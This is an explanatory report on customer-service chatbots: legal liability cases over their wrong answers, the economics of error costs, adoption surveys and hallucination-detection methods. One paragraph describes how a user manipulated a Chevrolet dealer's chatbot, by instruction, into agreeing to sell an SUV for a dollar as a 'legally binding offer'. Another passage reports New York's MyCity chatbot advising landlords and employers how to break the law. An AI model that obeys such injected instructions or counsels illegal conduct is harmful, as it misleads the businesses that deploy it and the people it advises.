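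McDonald's is returning to AI order-taking. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) describes ArchIQ, a system that will take drive-through orders, track stock and weigh bags before they leave the window. The American rollout is due to start in 2027. Weighing could catch a missing portion of fries, which lowers a restaurant's accuracy whoever takes the order. It can't catch a misheard order, because the system will expect the weight of the order it recorded. Gritton (2026), in *QSRs move beyond tech testing to launch*, sees a wider shift among fast-food companies from testing separate tools to connecting them and looking for measurable results.

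Burger King has also put an AI assistant, called Patty, in its employees' headsets. It listens for certain key words as one signal of how friendly the service is. Chick-fil-A has refused to use AI to take orders, citing hospitality. In the 2026 study it was the slowest of the 13 chains, at 7 minutes 6 seconds, yet 98% of its shoppers were satisfied, which suggests why it might see little to gain from AI.

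Drive-through AI is still unusual among restaurants. Restaurant Dive (2026) cites a February National Restaurant Association report in which only 6% of restaurants used AI for customer orders. Many of the others have no drive-through, and a small restaurant can't spread the cost of a voice system over hundreds of sites as Taco Bell can.

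## Who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer

When a drive-through gets an order wrong, the restaurant usually remakes it within minutes. A wrong answer from a support chatbot can cost a customer hundreds of dollars, and the customer and the company may disagree about who should bear the loss. The best-known decision on that question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body.

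### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the correct policy ruled out requests made after the trip.

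Moffatt booked two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up the defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the "separate legal entity" wording to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

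The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which requires five things: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five. On reliance, Air Canada objected that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its site, but it couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part over another. Rivers gave the least reasoning for the finding of carelessness. Air Canada offered no evidence of how the chatbot worked or how anyone had checked it, so the decision gives little idea of how much testing would count as reasonable care.

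Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. Its own itemised figures give damages of C$670.88.)

The Air Canada chatbot may not have hallucinated. The airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been giving a badly written scripted reply. The tribunal's reasoning applies in either case. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

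The Moffatt decision also carries little formal weight. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, note that the decision doesn't bind South African courts, but they think those courts could well adopt similar reasoning. South Africa has no reported chatbot case of its own.

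### The clinic whose chatbot invented qualifications

A judgment of 12 May 2026 by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, is a stronger authority on company chatbots. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments and is run by two doctors known to the public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, neither of whom has completed specialist training. When someone asked the clinic's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes. In answer to further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany.

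This was a hallucination in the strict sense. According to the clinic, its contractor had given the chatbot only the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides accepted that these contained no such claim. The website had at some point advertised other doctors at the clinic as specialists, which may have led to the chatbot's claim. The full judgment is available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case.

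The court rejected the clinic's argument that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its answers therefore weren't the clinic's own conduct. The clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on what it wrote. After the association complained, the clinic had added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist", which the judges took as proof of that control. The court reasoned that if the repair was that easy, the clinic could have made it before launch. Prospective patients were bound to ask about qualifications, and companies in health care have to meet a stricter standard.

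The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The judges knew of no evidence for this. They thought many customers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and said the clinic was unlikely to have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

The case was about stopping the statements, so no patient received any money. The court banned the clinic from repeating them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay the costs of the lawsuit and €260 towards the association's costs of sending a warning. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June.

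### When the defendant is an AI provider

Air Canada and the clinic used chatbots on their websites to answer questions about their own services. Several other cases involve general AI providers, whose systems answer questions about anything. In those cases, the person harmed may never have used the system.

In Munich, two related publishing companies sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one company's name with the German word for "scam". That search produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious practices. The system had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publishers.

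The Munich Regional Court's judgment, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, though most news reports followed in June. Google relied on earlier rulings under which a search engine is liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out why the court refused to apply them:

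- The summaries were in Google's own words and had their own structure.
- They contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- The publishers would otherwise have had no good remedy, since the owners of those pages hadn't made the false claims.

The court also found it feasible for Google to check each summary against the pages behind it, which is essentially a grounding check. It rejected the argument that readers could follow the links, because a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

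The ruling is an interim injunction, again with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, and it awards no damages. Google called the problem "specific and narrow errors" and announced an appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). Google had one month to file the appeal, and it isn't known whether it did, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the same result through different laws. But in a 2025 Frankfurt case, the court accepted such liability only in principle and dismissed the claim because the disputed summary was not false.

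Providers have won cases elsewhere. In June 2025, a user of a Chinese chatbot asked about a university and got the wrong campus address. Its replies included repeated claims that the address was right, a promise of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026.

According to *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, 2026), the court found that an AI system isn't a legal person, so its promise didn't bind the provider. The court also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant the provider was liable only if it was at fault. It found that the provider wasn't at fault, because it had warned users about errors and taken steps to reduce them, and that the user had shown no actual harm. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final. Liang's summary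 for the law firm Gowling WLG, *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, lists retrieval among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend such claims.

In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss.

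| Case | Whose system | Result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, British Columbia, 2024 | Company's own service chatbot | Airline pays C$812.02 | None reported |
| Aesthetify, Hamm, 2026 | Company's own service chatbot | Clinic banned from repeating the claims | Allowed; judgment not final in June 2026 |
| AI Overviews, Munich, 2026 | General AI provider | Google banned from repeating most of the claims, for now | Announced by Google; filing unconfirmed |
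| Campus address, Hangzhou, 2026 | General AI provider | Provider wins | None; final |
| Walters, Georgia, 2025 | General AI provider | Provider wins | None reported |

Five cases under four legal systems are too few to establish a rule, but the difference between the two kinds of defendant is easy to understand. An airline knows its own fares and invites customers to rely on its website, while the provider of a general chatbot can't know every campus address. Warnings about errors helped the providers in Hangzhou and Georgia, but the Hamm court gave no weight to the idea that customers already know chatbots are unreliable. Putting "AI can make mistakes" under a support chat probably won't give a company much protection.

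### Why a chatbot couldn't sell a car for a dollar

A company can be responsible for its chatbot's false information without being bound by every promise the chatbot makes. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV worth more than $50,000, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer never handed over the car, and no court ruled on the matter.

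Bakke would probably have lost. Courts generally judge an offer by how a reasonable person in the customer's position would understand it, and no reasonable person would think a dealer meant to sell a new SUV for a dollar. Bakke had even less reason to believe the offer, because he had dictated its wording. A buyer who knows a price is a mistake also generally can't hold the seller to it.

Moffatt had done nothing to coax the answer out of the chatbot, and a 90-day period for refund requests is believable. Rivers found Air Canada liable for carelessly misinforming a customer who then lost money, not for breaking a contract to give a late refund, although the award was about what the refund would have been. Bakke couldn't have used the same argument, because he hadn't reasonably relied on the chatbot and had lost nothing.

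Many cases will fall between these two. A customer might haggle with a shop's chatbot until it offers 20% off, a discount a human clerk could plausibly give. The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. The company's position is weaker still if it lets the chatbot complete sales, because the customer then has good reason to think the chatbot's offers are real.

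### Regulators and insurers

Regulators have mostly warned companies about chatbot errors rather than punished them. In a 2023 report on banks' chatbots, the CFPB warned that a bank could break consumer law if its chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise that a customer was exercising a legal right. The US Federal Trade Commission went further with DoNotPay, which it accused of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed as well as a lawyer. In 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000, based on the advertising rather than any particular false answer.

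The Munich court held that the European Union's AI Act only lets victims of a false answer complain to a supervisory authority, so the publishers had to rely on ordinary German law. Liang describes Chinese regulation as strict about illegal content and more pragmatic about accuracy.

Some insurance now covers chatbot errors, but insurers can also exclude them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that covers companies sued over an AI tool's mistakes. It pays only if the tool performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The company still bears the cost of the errors it expected from the start. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional clauses, available from January 2026, that exclude generative AI claims from general liability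 cover, so a company's general liability policy may not cover its chatbot.

### When the savings cover the mistakes

Whether a chatbot is worth its mistakes depends on three numbers. Let s be the saving per conversation, after the cost of running the chatbot. Let e be the share of conversations in which it makes an error, and c the average cost of an error to the company. Automation pays if

s > e × c

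and the break-even cost of an error is s / e. If a conversation saves $4 and 1% of conversations contain an error, the break-even cost is $4 / 0.01 = $400. The company makes money if its average error costs less than that, and loses money if it costs more.

The error rate matters a great deal. The table includes the estimated 21.9% hallucination rate of the Korean financial chatbot discussed earlier and the CFPB's older figure of $0.70 saved per conversation.

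| Error rate | Break-even cost if a conversation saves $4 | If it saves $0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $4,000 | $700 |
| 1% | $400 | $70 |
| 5% | $80 | $14 |
| 21.9% | $18 | $3.20 |

Staff also make mistakes, so only the chatbot's extra errors should count against it. If employees would have given an equally costly wrong answer in 0.5% of the same conversations, the chatbot adds only half a percentage point to the error rate, and the break-even cost doubles to $800.

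A remade burger might cost a restaurant $3 in ingredients and labour. Even if one order in ten needs remaking, the average cost is 30 cents per order, and most of that isn't extra if staff make mistakes about as often as the voice system. A drive-through voice system can therefore be profitable at an error rate that would be alarming in a bank.

A chatbot's wrong statement about a fare cost Air Canada C$812, not counting employees' time or the bad publicity. If a chatbot saves C$4 per conversation, the airline would need 203 conversations to recover that. A wrong answer about a loan can be worse. A customer who borrows $20,000 over five years pays about $560 more in interest at 7% than at 6%, so a chatbot that quotes a rate one point too low could lead to a dispute over more than the $400 break-even cost.

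With medicines, even the average cost of an error is hard to estimate. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 about a drug leads to an injury that costs the company $5 million, and the others cost nothing. The average cost per error is $500, which is above the break-even point. But a company that has seen 2,000 wrong answers still has about an 82% chance of having seen no injury, in which case its records would show no losses from errors.

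The rule also counts only what the company pays. Moffatt spent 15 months pursuing C$650, which most customers won't do. If one in fifty such errors leads to a payment of C$812 and the rest lead to none, the average error costs the airline about C$16. The chatbot then looks very profitable, while the other 49 customers bear their own losses. Liability brings the company's costs closer to the harm its chatbot does only if people bring claims.

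### One false policy told to thousands

A chatbot that gets an airline's bereavement policy wrong may misinform everyone who asks about it, while an employee who misremembers the policy misinforms only the customers they serve. The calculation so far has left this out by treating errors as independent of one another.

Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations, saves $4 in each, and makes an error in 1% of them. It saves $400,000 before the cost of its 1,000 errors. If the errors are scattered over many subjects, most will be minor, such as a wrong opening hour, and at an average of $20 each they cost $20,000. But if all 1,000 errors come from customers asking about one policy that the chatbot gets wrong every time, and the company owes each customer $650, they cost $650,000, which is more than the chatbot saved. A manager who estimated the average cost from scattered errors would have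 approved the chatbot in both cases.

Testing may not reveal the difference. If a company reviews 100 randomly chosen conversations, there is a 37% chance that none concerns the policy in question. The costs can also grow faster than the number of customers, because a thousand people with the same complaint are more likely to attract a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator than a thousand with different complaints.

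A repeated error does have one advantage, which is that the company can correct it for everyone at once. The cost then depends mainly on how long it takes to notice:

cost = customers misinformed per day × days until the correction × cost per customer

Air Canada's representative acknowledged the misleading words 89 days after Moffatt's conversation. The decision doesn't record how many other people received the same answer. If ten people a day had received it and each was owed C$650, the airline would have owed about C$580,000 over those 89 days.

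Once a German-style injunction bans a particular statement, each repetition can cost up to €250,000. At that maximum, a chatbot that saves €4 per conversation breaks even if it repeats the statement once in every 62,500 conversations. An instruction in the prompt is unlikely to be that reliable, so the clinic's decision to add a crude word filter seems sensible.

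## How far errors have limited chatbots in customer service

In recent surveys, managers who run customer service named old computer systems, data security and cost more often than false answers when asked what holds AI back. This suggests that not many companies have rejected chatbots to avoid paying for their wrong answers.

### What service managers say

Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026) covers more than 550 customer service decision-makers in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Sendbird's *From experimental to essential* describes a 2025 survey of more than 100 service leaders by CCW Europe, which runs industry events. Verint's *4 Contact Center AI Trends for 2026* has answers from 500 contact centre leaders.

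| Survey | Obstacles named most often | False or inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Roland Berger | Old computer systems 39%; risks such as reputational damage 35%; budget 33% | No more than 18% |
| CCW Europe, reported by Sendbird | Data security 44%; lack of skills 44%; cost 39% | 36% |
| Verint | Connecting AI to existing systems 54%; data privacy 49% (when seeking approval) | No separate figure |

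Of the three surveys, only CCW Europe's lists hallucinations by name, and its respondents ranked them fairly close to the top. With about 100 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the order of the top four could easily be different.

The categories also overlap. A manager who fears a case like Air Canada's might choose "reputational damage" in Roland Berger's survey rather than "too inaccurate". Old computer systems can also cause false answers, because a chatbot that can't look up a customer's order has to reply without it. And all three publishers sell help with AI projects, so they can win business from a client with old computer systems but not from one who thinks AI can't be trusted.

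Still, managers are going ahead with AI. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) found that 91% of 321 service leaders felt pressure from executives to implement it. In a later survey of 199 leaders, Gartner (2026) found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while total service budgets had grown by 2%.

Gartner (2026) reports that only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their AI projects. Its analyst Eric Keller attributes this more to a mismatch with customer expectations than to the technology's limits. In Roland Berger's survey, however, 95% of respondents using AI said its impact had met or exceeded expectations. These findings are compatible because a project can meet expectations without making money.

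### What customers object to

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Of these, 49% said they would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7% had used one the last time they needed help. That share has not changed significantly since 2022, although chatbots have become much more capable.

The same customers were about three times as likely to have used a general tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini. These tools also make things up, and they usually have less access to a company's records and policies than its own chatbot. Fear of false answers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people avoid company chatbots. Keller attributes the avoidance to earlier chatbots that misunderstood customers, gave generic information or made it harder to reach a person. In the survey, 87% called access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI.

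Only 27% of survey respondents said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Suppose a chatbot disappoints one user in ten at each contact, and 73% of those disappointed users never come back. After five contacts each, nearly a third of the original users would be gone. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but on these assumptions a modest failure rate could keep usage low for years.

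Other consumer surveys have had similar results. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 20,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it. Respondents' main worries about companies' use of AI were misuse of personal data (53%), being unable to reach a person (50%) and job losses (47%).

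For *The future of customer service* (2026), Qualtrics asked 7,001 consumers to rate their latest service contact. AI agents scored 4.41 for friendliness and 4.08 for understanding the problem. Their score for understanding was only slightly below the 4.16 average across all channels, although Qualtrics emphasizes the gap between friendliness and understanding. When a problem went unresolved, ratings were 37% lower for understanding and 34% lower for knowledge. These drops are too similar to show that misunderstanding does more damage than wrong information, and customers who leave without a solution may give lower ratings for everything.

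Customers are also bad at noticing hallucinations, so surveys of them will detect unhelpful answers much more reliably than false ones. A customer who asks the same question three times without success knows that the chatbot has failed, but one who believes an invented refund rule may rate the conversation highly.

### Refusing, restricting and keeping staff behind the system

Some managers keep AI away from customers because of its errors. One manager quoted in CCW Europe's *AI in Contact Centres* says the technology isn't ready for use with customers, and uses it only for internal productivity to avoid "errant conversations".

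Such refusal seems uncommon, or at least temporary. In Roland Berger's survey, 46% of companies had no AI in customer service, but most of those planned to introduce it within a year or thought it very likely that they would. In the previous year's survey, 95% of companies were using it. Roland Berger attributes the drop largely to a narrower idea of what counts as AI, and partly to companies ending trials that saved little money or proved hard to expand.

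A more common response is to let the chatbot answer only simple questions. The most widespread use of AI in Roland Berger's survey, at 57% of AI-enabled operations, was automated status updates, such as telling a customer where a parcel is. The answer comes from a single record, so the chatbot has little room to invent anything. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot tracks parcels but sends every question about refunds to staff. It will rarely invent a refund rule, and the shop will still count as an AI adopter in a survey. Adoption figures can therefore look healthy even where the risk of errors limits chatbots mostly to simple tasks.

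Companies can also have staff take over conversations the AI can't finish or check its suggestions before replying. Tools that help employees find or draft answers were almost as common as status updates, at 55%. An employee who knows the returns policy can ignore a false suggestion, though a new or hurried employee may pass it on.

Only 17% of Roland Berger's respondents planned to automate customer service almost completely, down from 36% a year earlier, and 4% believed that technology could fully replace human agents. The report gives accuracy as one reason for this caution, along with data privacy, poor data and cost. The two surveys had different respondents, so part of the change may reflect who answered.

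### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's chats, and Klarna said it did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski announced that the company was hiring people again. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025).

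Klarna's hiring was smaller than the headlines suggested, starting with two freelance agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped flexible remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside firms. The new staff would therefore mostly replace other people rather than the chatbot.

The little outside evidence suggests that "lower quality" did not mean false answers. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024 and found it underwhelming because it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person, but he praised it for not hallucinating, Fortune reports. This was one person's test, but it fits the trade-off between making fewer errors and answering more questions.

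Klarna's assistant is also a large deployment that has lasted. It was still handling about two-thirds of inquiries when the hiring began, and Outsource Accelerator relays figures of 82% faster responses and 25% fewer repeat issues. By early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

None of these figures measures how often the chatbots gave wrong answers. The fall in repeat issues is encouraging, since customers who get a wrong answer often have to write again, but customers who believe the answer don't, so repeat issues don't capture every error. A chatbot can also be in service without a low error rate, as the Korean financial chatbot showed.

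### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. According to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025), the bot was meant to automate simple queries, and the bank expected it to reduce calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that calls were increasing, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The Market Online reports that the bank apologised in August and said the roles "were not redundant". Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* also reports that the bank confirmed its decision was wrong.

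The dispute was about how many calls were left for staff, not whether the bot had told customers anything false. The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot worked badly, because calls might have risen further without it. The bank mistakenly treated a forecast of saved work as if the saving had already happened.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

False answers played a much larger part in New York City. The city launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help businesses with local rules. In 2024, journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it and found that it encouraged people to break the law. Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC’s troubled chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords on discriminating against tenants with housing vouchers and employers on taking a share of their workers' tips.

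New York City kept its malfunctioning AI chatbot running. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes a panel at which Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government," although the city's chatbot had already failed in a similar way.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and announced that month that he would close the chatbot, almost two years after the tests. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he presented the decision as a way to save money and put the chatbot's cost at around half a million dollars. That is about 0.004% of the city's $12 billion budget gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that the savings couldn't close it.

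The budget can't have been the whole reason for closing the chatbot. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) notes that Mamdani also called it "functionally unusable". Its reputation made it an easy example of his predecessor's waste. But its false answers had been public knowledge since 2024, and they weren't enough to close it until the mayor changed. A city government also has less to fear from such errors than a shop does, because people who need to know its rules can't go elsewhere.

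### Fewer call centre jobs, except where there are more

Errors do not seem to have kept chatbots from doing useful work, since call centres now employ fewer people. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

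The workforce data company also compares call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in both grew together until ChatGPT appeared. Call centre employment then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing, so a general slump in office work probably isn't the cause. The comparison doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as better apps and websites that let customers solve problems themselves. Companies moving jobs abroad could explain losses in rich countries, where the decline began, but that alone wouldn't explain a fall in the world total.

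Contact centres and related business services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 4%, bringing the total to 1.68 million. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports the trade association's view that AI has helped. A country can gain jobs while the world loses them if companies elsewhere send it more of their work, so this growth may not contradict the trend. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment growth in Philippine outsourcing is slowing even though revenue continues to rise.

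In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that growth doesn't show that AI has displaced nobody, because hiring might have been stronger without it. A simple calculation shows why job totals say so little about how well a chatbot works:

staff hours = number of contacts × share left to staff × hours per contact

Suppose a chatbot correctly resolves 20% of a company's contacts, but the number of contacts grows by 10% and the ones left to staff take 15% longer because the chatbot handles the easy ones. The company then needs about 1% more staff hours than before (1.10 × 0.80 × 1.15 ≈ 1.01), even though the chatbot works.

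Now suppose the company also gives its staff an AI assistant. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which such help raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%. With that gain, the company would need only 1.01 / 1.15, or 88%, of the original staff hours, even though the chatbot's error rate hasn't changed. A fall in employment is evidence that AI is doing some of the work, but it can't show how much more work companies would give chatbots that never invented anything.

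The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by April 2026, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The trade magazine also puts annual staff turnover at between 30% and 45%, so employers can shrink quickly by not replacing everyone who leaves. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 service leaders, 63% were reducing staff gradually as people left, while 31% had made or were planning layoffs because of AI. A company that shrinks through turnover can also start hiring again if its chatbot performs poorly, without a public reversal like Commonwealth Bank's.

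## Checking or withholding an answer before the customer sees it

Companies often limit chatbots to simple questions, such as where a parcel is. To let a chatbot answer harder ones, such as questions about refunds, a company can add software that checks each draft reply and withholds the doubtful ones. The software may compare the reply with the company's documents, use another model to evaluate it, check whether the chatbot gives the same answer twice, or apply formal rules.

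### Comparing each claim with its source

A grounding check compares the chatbot's draft reply with the passages in its prompt. Software splits the reply into separate claims, and a classifier labels each one as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the passages. One unsupported claim is usually enough to stop the whole reply.

The check should stop the shoe shop's reply that allowed an exchange only with the original box, because no passage mentions the box. But if the software treats that reply as a single claim, the classifier may label it supported because most of it matches the passages. And if the search missed the passage about sale shoes, the classifier can compare a reply only with the 30-day rule and will approve a refund that the shop doesn't offer.

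Many sentences in a support chat make no factual claim. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two ready-made checkers, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, on a chatbot that gives legal information. They caught 97% and 98% of the hallucinations, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were correct. They often flagged harmless suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks. The paper's own checker filters these out. Using GPT-4o mini, it caught 94% of the hallucinations, and 54% of its flags were correct.

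Searching the conversation for the chatbot's words doesn't work well either. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) looked at the values, such as amounts or dates, that agents enter when they use other software. Between 51% and 57% of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation. If a shop's chatbot requests an £80 refund, a text search may find "£80" in the customer's message, even though it was the price of a different pair of shoes.

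### Asking a second model for a verdict

A model judge receives the question, the passages, the draft reply and an instruction that defines an unsupported answer. It returns a verdict on the whole reply. This is easier to set up than a claim-by-claim check, but a bare verdict doesn't identify the faulty claim.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon, compared a judge with other checkers. They collected 3,224 answers that three language models had written from supplied documents, favouring questions where a wrong answer was likely. People checked every sentence and found something unsupported in 35% of the answers. The researchers also used an older collection, RAGTruth.

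The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other methods included SelfCheckGPT, which has a model write several more answers and checks whether they agree with the original, and a small Mistral model trained on labelled examples. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Checker | Test | Wrong answers caught | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
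| Claude judge | New collection | 82% | 29% |
| Claude judge | RAGTruth | 86% | 20% |
| Trained Mistral model | New collection | 77% | 30% |
| Trained Mistral model | RAGTruth | 70% | 9% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | New collection | 73% | 23% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | RAGTruth | 92% | 73% |

The judge did about as well as the methods that need training data. Adding three worked examples to its prompt, or running the prompt through an automatic optimiser, didn't improve its overall score. These models are old, and a newer judge may do better. But the task is hard for people too. Even after training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the label for each answer combined several annotators' judgments.

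All the checkers did worse when the supplied text was longer than 5,000 characters. A support chatbot can easily use more text than that, since five passages of 1,500 characters come to 7,500.

A checker can also look excellent on an easy test. The trained Mistral model caught 99% of errors, with almost no false alarms, in a collection where a language model had written the wrong answers on request. Deliberate errors differ from natural ones in ways a classifier can learn. A company offered a checker with 99% accuracy should therefore ask where the errors in the test came from.

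A buyer should also compare products on the same test. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that a checker's score depends heavily on how a test divides and labels the text. In the paper's example, the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

A company can check answers more accurately by reading a second model's internal values than by asking that model for a verdict. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, passed the documents, question and answer through a model and trained a simple classifier on the values in its middle layers. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random bad answer gets a higher risk score than a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The classifier beat the same model's direct verdict by at least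 0.166 in all four models tested. The company needs access to the checking model's internal values, but the chatbot itself can run on a rented model.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the errors but also wrongly flags 5% of the good answers. The checker stops 240 errors, lets 60 through and blocks 485 good answers. About two-thirds of the answers it blocks are good, because good answers far outnumber wrong ones.

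In general, if b is the share of answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers caught and f the share of good answers flagged, then

share of alarms that are correct = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A checker seems more precise when the chatbot is wrong more often. If 3% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, 33% of the checker's alarms are correct. If about 21.9% are wrong, as with the Korean financial chatbot, 82% of the same checker's alarms are correct.

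False alarms cost money because staff have to deal with the blocked answers. Suppose each automated answer saves $4, which the company loses if the checker blocks it. Blocking 725 answers then costs $2,900 and prevents 240 errors, so the checker pays for itself if an error costs more than about $12. The table applies the same calculation to some of the measured rates, ignoring the cost of running the checker.

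| Rates used | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Good answers blocked | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 80% caught, 5% flagged | 240 | 60 | 485 | $12 |
| Trained Mistral, RAGTruth: 70%, 9% | 210 | 90 | 873 | $21 |
| Claude judge, RAGTruth: 86%, 20% | 258 | 42 | 1,940 | $34 |
| Claude judge, new collection: 82%, 29% | 246 | 54 | 2,813 | $50 |

Even the last of these would be worth using on questions about fares or loans. It would make little sense for questions about opening hours, where a mistake costs the company almost nothing and the checker would send more than a quarter of good answers to staff.

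### Asking the same question ten times

When no document contains the answer, software can still test whether the chatbot answers consistently. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a widely used detector in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The detector targets arbitrary errors, where the answer changes with the random choices a model makes as it writes.

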